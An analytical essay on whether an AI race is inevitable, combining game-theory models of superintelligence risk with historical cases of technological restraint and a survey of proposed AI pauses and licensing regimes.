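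The more dangerous a country thinks superintelligence is, the less it needs to trust its rival in order to hold back. A country that puts the risk at 6% should hold back only if it thinks there is less than an 11% chance that its rival is building superintelligence. That threshold rises to 53% if it puts the risk at 10%, and to 80% if it puts the risk at 20%.

The two countries also have to agree about the danger. Suppose the United States puts the risk at 10% and China puts it at 2%. China would build even if it were sure that the United States would hold back. Knowing this, the United States would build too, although it expects a payoff of −5.5. The less worried country therefore decides the outcome for both, much as in the unilateralist's curse.

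A bigger prize for building alone makes restraint harder. If the prize were 50 instead of 10, and the other numbers stayed the same, a country would be tempted to break away at any risk below about 31%, rather than 5.5%. If the prize stayed at 10 but a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, restraint would be easier, because that limit would fall from 5.5% to about 0.6%.

The most important assumption in this game is that a second builder adds no danger, so a country whose rival is building may as well join in. But each project could cause a catastrophe separately. If each had an independent chance *d* of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 2*d* − *d*². Above a risk of about 4.8%, a country would then do better to hold back even if its rival was building, because the danger added by its own project would outweigh the benefit. Above 5.5%, it would do better to hold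 back whatever its rival did, so neither country would need to trust the other. Anyone who says that a country must race because its rivals are racing is assuming that its own entry won't make the outcome much more dangerous.

### What the published models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every team tries to build AI and can choose only how careful to be, not whether to take part. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. All teams have the same level of *enmity*, *e*, which is how much each minds a rival's success. At *e* = 0 they don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

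When none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. The table uses the model's formulas with *μ* set to 1, which means that a team that drops all precautions could gain as much ground as the most capable team has over the least capable.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
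|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more hostility between them. More surprisingly, it is also more likely when every team's capability is known. The leading team then cuts more corners the closer its nearest rival is, and takes almost no precautions when the two are level. When capabilities are unknown, teams usually still cut corners, but the winner is less reckless on average.

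This result concerns knowledge of how capable a rival is, so it doesn't count against inspections under an agreement, which would check whether a rival is building AI at all. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to be more careful than competition would make them. Their model shows how dangerous a race could be, but it can't show that anyone has to enter one, because it assumes that every team races.

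*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) treats restraint as an option for countries. It accepts, for the sake of argument, two beliefs that people give as reasons for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. It argues that if both beliefs are true, a race is too dangerous to be worth winning. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system able to overpower every army would be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government.

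Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries are in a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The example illustrates their conclusion but doesn't establish it, because they chose a prize for racing alone that is far smaller than the reward for cooperating. A government that puts the risk at 3% and the prize at 10, as in the earlier game, would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

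Their better argument is that the prize and the danger grow together. A country could gain a decisive lead only if its AI improved so fast that no rival could catch up, and it would then have very little time to work out how to control each new system. If progress were slower, control would be easier, but rivals could keep up. This weakens the case for racing to be first to superintelligence, though countries would still have an incentive to compete because they could gain a lot from ordinary AI in their factories, hospitals and armies.

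Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state would go ahead. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with national survival would choose the 10% risk. Its reason would be fear of China's plans, so reliable evidence that China was not building could change its decision. Katzke and Futerman think such evidence is obtainable, because a project on this scale would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI.

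*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries of unequal strength, a leader and a laggard, each of which either pauses or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Besides the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, the model produces a case in which both countries pause whatever the other does, and one in which the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. A race is most likely when the two are almost level. A smaller prize makes a joint pause easier to sustain, as does moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

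Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but they admit that the conditions for a joint pause currently look limited. They expect this to change because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as a catastrophe. They cite scientists' warnings and opinion polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The model, however, uses the beliefs of the governments making the decision, and polls are an indirect guide to those.

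### Companies under a government

Two companies can face the same dilemmas as two countries, but they usually have a government above them that can change the payoffs. In the game with a 3% risk, building alone brings 6.7 and joint restraint brings 4. A penalty of more than 2.7 for building would make restraint the better choice for a company whose rival was also holding back, and a penalty of more than 4.85 would make it the better choice even if the rival was building. Competition between American companies is therefore a reason for American law to apply to all of them, and it doesn't show that slowing down is impossible.

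A company will answer, correctly, that its government can't penalise foreign rivals. But nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so two governments could between them penalise most of them. The strongest form of the competition premise therefore depends on how those two governments see each other.

### Are the United States and China racing?

Many Americans in power say that competition forces countries and companies to build AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. The Trump administration called its 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that the United States should speed up its innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

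People who argue that competition forces countries and companies to build AI can point to some evidence from China. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, cited his announcement when it argued that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The founder of DeepSeek has also said that his company's goal is artificial general intelligence.

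Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China's government is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They see no public sign of such an effort, and much less secrecy than there was around nuclear weapons. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of those actors work for technology companies, which benefit if their government sees regulation as helping China. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025, mainly concerns spreading AI through industry and public services.

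This is better evidence of China's stated policy than of its intentions. A government with a secret project would probably not mention it, and ambitious companies could take a country to the frontier without any state plan. But Alibaba's announcement shows only what Alibaba wants. American companies have announced similar goals and larger budgets without committing their own government to a race. The Chinese and American governments were also discussing AI with each other in 2026.

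In the game, two people who agree about the danger of AI can give opposite advice because they disagree about what China will do. If the risk is 10%, the United States should hold back unless it thinks China is more likely than not to build superintelligence. Someone who reads the Chinese evidence as Rendall and colleagues do would put that chance well below one half, while someone who treats Alibaba's plan as national policy would put it far above.

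Some people who take the danger seriously want the United States to race anyway. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a comfortable lead would let the country slow down near the end of the race and use the time to work on alignment. For this to work, China would have to stay behind without attacking, and the American government would have to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues consider both doubtful. A lead also provides less safety if spies can steal the leader's methods or if the laggard takes more risks to catch up.

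The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to Chinese customers under certain conditions. Officials may hope to keep China dependent on American technology, or simply want Nvidia to have the revenue. Either motive makes sense in an ordinary trade rivalry but would be a strange reason to supply an opponent close to building a decisive weapon.

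## Which powerful technologies have been held back, and why?

Governments, companies and scientists have delayed or given up many technologies that looked useful at the time. In comments on an online forum, Matthijs Maas says he has collected about 160 candidate cases, but warns that many need much more investigation. In some cases a single country or company chose restraint, in some several parties agreed to it, and in others outsiders imposed it. Maas has rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how far it might apply to advanced AI, though he calls these ratings subjective.

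The examples in his essay for Verfassungsblog vary widely. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", radioactive material for scattering over an enemy. The physicist Edward Teller wanted a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. In the early 1990s the American military's research agency ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think".

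Maas believes that people underestimate how often powerful technologies have been held back. They remember the weapons that armies used and the treaties that failed, but cancelled projects get little mention, and secret ones may leave no record. People who come across a cancelled project often assume it could never have worked.

Maas's list can't show how common restraint is, because he set out to collect cases of it, just as Ogburn and Thomas set out to collect inventions made twice. Some entries are also doubtful, such as the Tokugawa ban on firearms, a story historians have mostly rejected. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel much further without a long stop.

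A sceptic could argue that many other technologies were abandoned because they worked poorly or were no longer needed. Engineers never found a good way to shield the crew of a nuclear-powered aircraft from its reactor, and long-range missiles soon made the aircraft unnecessary. Under Project West Ford, the United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, then lost interest because communications satellites worked better. Maas accepts that some governments gave up a technology because they thought it unworkable, expensive or redundant, and that others did so because of political infighting. He finds only "a few cases" in which concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure seems to have been decisive. Those cases are the useful precedents for AI, because restraining AI would mean holding back a technology that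 works and makes money.

### Ordinary delays

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks restraint is so ordinary that examples are easy to find. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she points out that people don't build most of the machines they could build, because most would be useless. She puts superintelligence in the same category if it would probably destroy its makers.

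She then lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and much of medicine. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. It is hard to say how many people died because of the ban, since there is still no licensed vaccine two decades after it ended. But the ban does show that a government can block important research for a generation. Drug companies also spend years on trials before they can sell a drug, and hardly anyone calls this an impossible interference with progress.

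Drug regulation is a better precedent for a delay than for a permanent ban. Regulators expect most safe and effective drugs to reach patients eventually, and the company that waits for approval usually keeps its patent. Grace's argument is also mainly about delay. She complains that people treat any economic pressure as if it were infinite, and so dismiss as worthless any rule that wouldn't stop every project and any delay that wouldn't last forever.

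AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. One of the three cases its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied was geoengineering, in which aircraft would spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No large country does it, because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small. Most climate scientists oppose the research, which makes it hard to fund, and environmental groups campaign against particular experiments.

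Heninger's second case was nuclear power. Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. The third was human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. Nobody ran one for Covid until regulators had approved several vaccines. The ethics boards that review medical research get the blame if a trial kills someone, but little credit if it saves lives, so they have an incentive to refuse.

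In all three cases, limits on use also slowed development. Companies that built fewer reactors learned less about how to build them cheaply, and expensive reactors attracted fewer buyers. But AI Impacts admits it's unclear how tempted anyone was to pursue these technologies. Most of the benefit of a cooler planet or an earlier vaccine would have gone to the public, and a drug company could not have charged for all the lives its vaccine saved. AI developers can charge for much of what their models do, so they face a more direct temptation.

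### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In April 1974 he gathered a small group of leading scientists, including James Watson, to discuss the dangers.

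They published a letter that July asking all biologists to stop two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could assess the risks. As *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains, one kind gave bacteria resistance to drugs they could not already resist. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. The letter also advised scientists not to insert other animal genes "lightly".

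Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it, and it was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Berg says the same in an article for the Nobel Prize website. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until February 1975, when some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under strict conditions. The more dangerous the experiment, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside it. The scientists at Asilomar kept a few experiments off limits.

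The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American biology, issued detailed rules in 1976 and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke them. The first known breach came within a year. Several laboratories were racing to put the rat insulin gene into bacteria, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that officials had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results, repeated the work with a certified plasmid and announced its success in May 1977 without mentioning the first attempt. When the breach became public, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists had been wondering how the team finished so quickly when a Harvard group under the same rules was taking much longer.

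So competition did tempt scientists to cheat, but only slightly, and colleagues noticed. Scientists also gave up little under the moratorium. They expected to restart within a year, and the industry that would sell genetically engineered insulin did not exist yet. According to an essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns for public control of genetic technology, Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, more than any of the rules. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules over the following years, as experiment after experiment caused no harm.

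Human cloning has stayed off limits for longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Dozens of countries then outlawed the cloning of people. The United States never passed a national ban, although several states did. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 that it had cloned a baby but never produced any evidence. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, which suggests that someone determined enough could clone a person. But few people want to, because the attempt would probably cause many miscarriages and might produce a sick child, and hardly any parents would pay for a result that ordinary fertility treatment can nearly match.

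Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that the child can pass on to its own children. The tool CRISPR made this much easier from 2012. *Trust in Science* finds that biologists responded much as they had in the 1970s, with private discussions, then a published call for a ban and a large conference. The organisers of that conference, held in Washington in December 2015, said it would be irresponsible to go ahead without better evidence of safety and broad public agreement.

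Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited human embryos and that a woman had given birth to twin girls from them. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter human cells. Another woman later gave birth to a third child with edited genes. Chinese investigators said that he had forged his ethical approval. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China then made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, including many who would accept editing once it was safe.

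Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment since, but the restraint is weakening. In 2025 several American start-ups began raising money for research on edited embryos, and said they first wanted to establish that the editing was safe. Grace notes that countries have mostly avoided human genetic modification without any explicit agreement, although it might make their people more competitive. The rules failed to stop one man, but the damage was limited to three children and their families, and lawmakers had time to respond.

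### Nuclear and biological weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them in 2026. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that were started or seriously considered, and says governments gave up most of them.

Sweden came close to building a nuclear bomb. Its defence scientists began research in 1945, and in the 1950s its military commanders publicly asked for nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's organisation campaigned against the bomb. The government kept postponing a decision while research continued, then signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and closed the programme. Nuclear weapons would have taken money from conventional forces, and many officials expected American help in a war. *Efficacy of AI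 Activism* estimates that protest accounted for only 1–15% of the influence on Sweden's decision. This estimate is a guess made after a few hours' research, but few historians would call protest the main cause.

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the government had less to fear. It was also negotiating an end to white rule, and its leaders may not have wanted to leave the bombs to their successors. The United States forced Taiwan to shut down its nuclear weapons programme in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist defected to the United States with evidence of it.

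The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives inspectors access to the nuclear facilities of members that have promised not to build bombs. Inspectors have a fairly good chance of finding a weapons programme, because it needs reactors or large enrichment plants. Even so, Iraq and Libya secretly broke their promises. North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers agreed to negotiate towards disarmament, but all still have nuclear weapons.

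The world came nearest to giving up the bomb in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States offered to hand its weapons to an international authority once strict controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused because the United States would have remained the only country with the bomb until then. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually treat this as a warning that a rival won't accept a plan that locks in another country's lead. They also note that governments briefly took radical proposals seriously in the first years after a frightening new technology appeared.

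Biological weapons are easier to hide. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme and ordered its stocks destroyed. His advisers had told him that germs were unreliable in battle, and that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from a cheap alternative that poorer countries could copy. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. Nearly every country has joined, but the convention gives nobody the power to inspect.

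The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, which appeared to make vaccines and other civilian medicines. Its laboratories employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the size of the programme only after one of its directors defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

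The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention for about twenty years. AI Impacts calls Soviet germ research the best example of a government secretly doing something that most people consider wrong. Yet most countries seem to have complied with the convention, and no army has used germs in a major war since 1945. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors could catch violators.

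### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable and did not catch fire, so manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. American consumers started to avoid spray cans, and the government banned CFCs in most of them in 1978. Manufacturers fought wider limits. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

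Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol. They first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century, then tightened the limits until rich countries had to stop almost completely by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010. Members could not buy CFCs from countries that stayed out, so no country could profit by refusing to join. A fund paid poorer countries to change their factories. Every country in the United Nations eventually ratified the agreement, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

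Some people violated the ban on CFCs. Smugglers sold them in the United States during the 1990s. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers were still using it. China's government closed illegal producers, and emissions fell sharply within a few years. Scientists could detect the emissions from measuring stations hundreds of kilometres away, but nobody could have detected a Soviet biological weapons laboratory that way.

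### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made a whole mirror cell, but biologists can already make some mirror molecules, which could be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

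In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or kill a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria would mostly be harmless to it too. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants worldwide. One of the signatories, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up the project. The group thought such a cell was at least ten years away and published a technical report of about 300 pages so that others could check the reasoning.

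Scientists who warned about mirror cells asked researchers not to try to make them, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. They disagree mainly about where to stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins, would help chemists produce mirror drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Some chemists think the danger is too remote to justify limits on that work.

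So far, the restraint on building mirror bacteria depends mostly on scientists' reputations and funders' decisions. Nobody has publicly defied it, but this is weak evidence that it will last, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium by now. Its supporters agreed unusually early, before any company depended on the technology and before any accident had occurred.

### Controls that failed

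Barnett and colleagues, by contrast, collect examples of restraint that failed. Catholic monarchs censored printers but could not stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but foreigners got hold of the designs. The American government tried to control strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up.

The British laws were older than Barnett and colleagues suggest. In 1719 Parliament banned skilled workers from going abroad to practise their trades, and later in the century it banned exports of textile machinery. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and within about a year had built spinning machines from memory in Rhode Island. William Cockerill also left Britain, and by 1799 he was building wool machinery in what is now Belgium. Searching ships for machines did not stop mechanics from leaving with the designs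 memorized. Parliament let workers leave freely from 1824 and ended the last controls on machinery in 1843.

The laws may have gained Britain some time. Slater's mill opened about twenty years after Richard Arkwright patented the spinning machine it copied, though American investors might not have wanted one much sooner anyway. But British manufacturers kept using the machines themselves. The laws were meant to keep a useful technology from other countries, and foreigners had strong reasons to break them.

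American officials faced a similar problem with encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies could generally export only software with short, 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found one such key by trying possible values on ordinary office computers for about eight days. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, far too many for anyone to try.

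In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The US government investigated him for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges, although Barnett and colleagues write that it prosecuted developers. His supporters also printed the program as a book, which they could legally export, and scanned it back into computers in Europe. The government promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials decode private calls with a warrant, but hardly anybody bought it, and a researcher found a serious flaw in it. The government dropped most of its export rules on encryption in 2000.

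*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats export controls on encryption as an example of poor regulation to avoid. The controls left millions of people outside the United States using browsers with weak encryption for years. But the strong version fit on a floppy disk and anyone could copy it for free, so foreign criminals and governments could easily get it, and the controls mostly exposed ordinary users.

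### Do substitutes explain the record?

Barnett and colleagues separate the successes from the failures by whether the technology had a close substitute. They argue that people can easily restrain a technology if something else does nearly the same job at nearly the same price, as coal and gas do for nuclear power. They accept that human cloning looks like a real exception, but point out that it would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. To predict how people will treat advanced AI, they look to a technology that nothing else could replace. They choose nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite all efforts to stop them.

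The test explains cloning quite well and fits the machinery and encryption cases. It fits CFCs less well. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986, when a treaty looked probable. Substitutes made the ban easier, but the prospect of a ban also led companies to look for them. Drago's example of renewable energy also suggests that people who want to restrain a technology don't have to wait for an alternative.

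Biological weapons are a harder case for the test. The United States and the Soviet Union both had enormous nuclear arsenals as a substitute for biological weapons, yet the Americans gave up their biological programme while the Soviets enlarged theirs. Soviet officials told their scientists that the Americans must be cheating too, and nobody could inspect either side to find out. Since both countries had the same alternative, something else must have mattered, such as trust, secrecy or the ambitions of the people in charge.

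Nuclear weapons only partly support the test. They are more destructive than any other technology and offer an immediate advantage, yet most governments that started programmes gave them up, and Sweden did not fall behind its neighbours as a result. Barnett and colleagues could reply that many of these countries were protected by a nuclear-armed ally instead. This is a reasonable explanation for South Korea or Taiwan, but hardly for South Africa, which had few allies. The record therefore supports the claim that *some* country will adopt a powerful technology, but counts against the claim that *every* country has to.

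Partial restraint may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe from AI. AI Impacts points out that the dangers of nuclear power grow roughly with the number of plants, while a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, restraint as successful as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would still fail, because the treaty left nine countries with the bomb. But governments could control their bombs, and they have less reason to want a superintelligence they can't control.

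Drago calls this test unfalsifiable too, because a determinist can say of any technology people leave alone that its advantages weren't decisive. One way to make the test falsifiable is to judge the advantages by what informed people believed beforehand. Swedish commanders thought they needed nuclear weapons to survive a Soviet attack, so by that standard Sweden is a counterexample, even if historians now think the commanders were wrong. The same standard would have to apply to AI. Many informed people expect a large and rapid advantage from it, but they disagree about whether its owner could control it.

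Even if the test is right, delay is still possible, as Barnett and colleagues accept. In 1974, biologists stopped valuable work that had no close substitute, and they kept to the pause for as long as they had promised.

### Conditions for restraint

The table compares the cases on six conditions that seem to have affected the result. The entries are rough judgements about the period when people were deciding.

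| Case and result | Substitutes | Speed of advantage | Visibility | Number of actors | Public aversion | Profit along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA: short pause, then rules | Few | Years | Low | Dozens of laboratories | Moderate | Little at first |
| Cloned or edited babies: mostly held | Fertility treatment, embryo screening | Decades | Low until a birth | Many laboratories and clinics | Strong | Little |
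| Nuclear weapons: limited to nine countries | An ally's protection, for some | Immediate | Fairly high | Dozens of governments | Strong in places | None from weapons |
| Biological weapons: mostly held, with a huge Soviet breach | Nuclear weapons, for some | Uncertain | Very low | Dozens of governments | Strong | None |
| CFCs: almost eliminated | Developed under threat of a ban | Already in use | High | Few large producers | Strong after 1985 | High |
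| Mirror bacteria: holding, but untested | Ordinary bacteria | None known | Low | Few laboratories | Strong among biologists | Some, from mirror molecules |
| British machinery: controls failed | None as good | Years | Low | Many foreign buyers | Almost none | High |
| Encryption: controls failed | None as good | Immediate | Very low | Anyone with a computer | Mostly against the controls | High |
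| Frontier AI: undecided | Existing and specialised AI, for some uses | Months to years | High for the largest training runs | About ten developers | Growing | Very high |

No single condition decides whether a technology is held back. CFCs were still profitable when governments banned them, and germ weapons were nearly invisible, yet most countries gave them up. Visibility does seem to affect how quickly others discover cheating. Scientists found the illegal CFCs within about six years, while the Soviet germ programme stayed largely hidden for almost twenty.

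Clear definitions also helped. A chemist can test whether a gas is a CFC, for example. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) finds that arms control works better when countries can clearly define what they are banning. It considers a broad ban on AI unlikely to succeed because AI has so many ordinary uses. A limit on the largest training runs would be much narrower, but AI Impacts warns that a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine. Anyone designing a pause would need to work out whether inspectors could check the chips inside.

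Profit is the biggest difference between AI and most of the technologies that have been held back. Developers sell every generation of AI models while they work on the next, whereas nobody could sell a half-finished nuclear weapon. A commenter on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that a company can train and release a model within a year and probably recover its costs a few years later, much sooner than the builder of a nuclear power station. Politicians who restrict AI therefore have to take visible gains away from voters and investors.

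The conditions that favour restraining AI may also get worse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After five years at that rate, a developer would need only about 1/243 as much, and a training run that now fills a huge data centre might fit in a much smaller, less conspicuous building. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that the spread of AI hardware and better algorithms could leave governments unable to restrain AI. Nuclear bombs, by contrast, still require material that is hard to produce.

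Maas himself doesn't expect restraint to be easy. He thinks countries and companies have found it easier to give up a technology on their own when the work was long, the reward uncertain, and there was nothing to sell until it was finished. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work, or if the public disliked it. In 2022, he judged that AI had these features weakly or not at all, and that it lacked many of the features that had made joint bans on weapons possible. Public dislike of AI has grown since then, but so has the money developers make from each new model.

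## What would a coordinated pause on AI require?

The requirements depend on the kind of pause, and recent proposals differ enormously. In March 2023, more than a thousand researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In its 2025 draft treaty, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a halt that could last decades. An argument that one of these pauses is useless or impossible may not apply to the other.

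### What would stop, for whom and until when

The mildest proposals only slow development. Amodei has outlined an American law that would include "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement. After training a powerful new model, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop a stronger one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit how much of a company's compute can go toward making models more capable. They propose a cap of 15%, checked by independent auditors, compared with 64% at the company in their example. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent a disaster, so they want governments to use that time to prepare a more durable agreement.

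OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that companies agree not to let their models pass a certain level until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. He would set the level partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but he hasn't said what the first level should be.

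Under a licensing regime, a company needs permission for each powerful model. Amodei's outline includes much of this. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that government bodies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and that the authorities could stop the training or use of any that failed. Licensing can result in a short delay or a complete halt, depending on how hard the tests are to pass.

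Stricter proposals would stop frontier training altogether. MIRI would cap the compute anyone may use to train a model. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would switch to making only chips that can run existing models but not train new ones.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives two conditions for lifting it: broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the statement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have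 a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently.

| Proposal | What stops | For whom | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023 | Training of systems beyond GPT-4 | All laboratories | Six months or more |
| Amodei's outline | Use of a new model to build its successor; models that fail safety tests | Developers under American law | 60 to 90 days; until the model passes |
| Larsen and Dean | Capabilities research above 15% of a company's compute | AI companies | Until a more durable agreement |
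| Pachocki's limits | Models beyond an agreed level | Companies that sign | Until a monitoring milestone |
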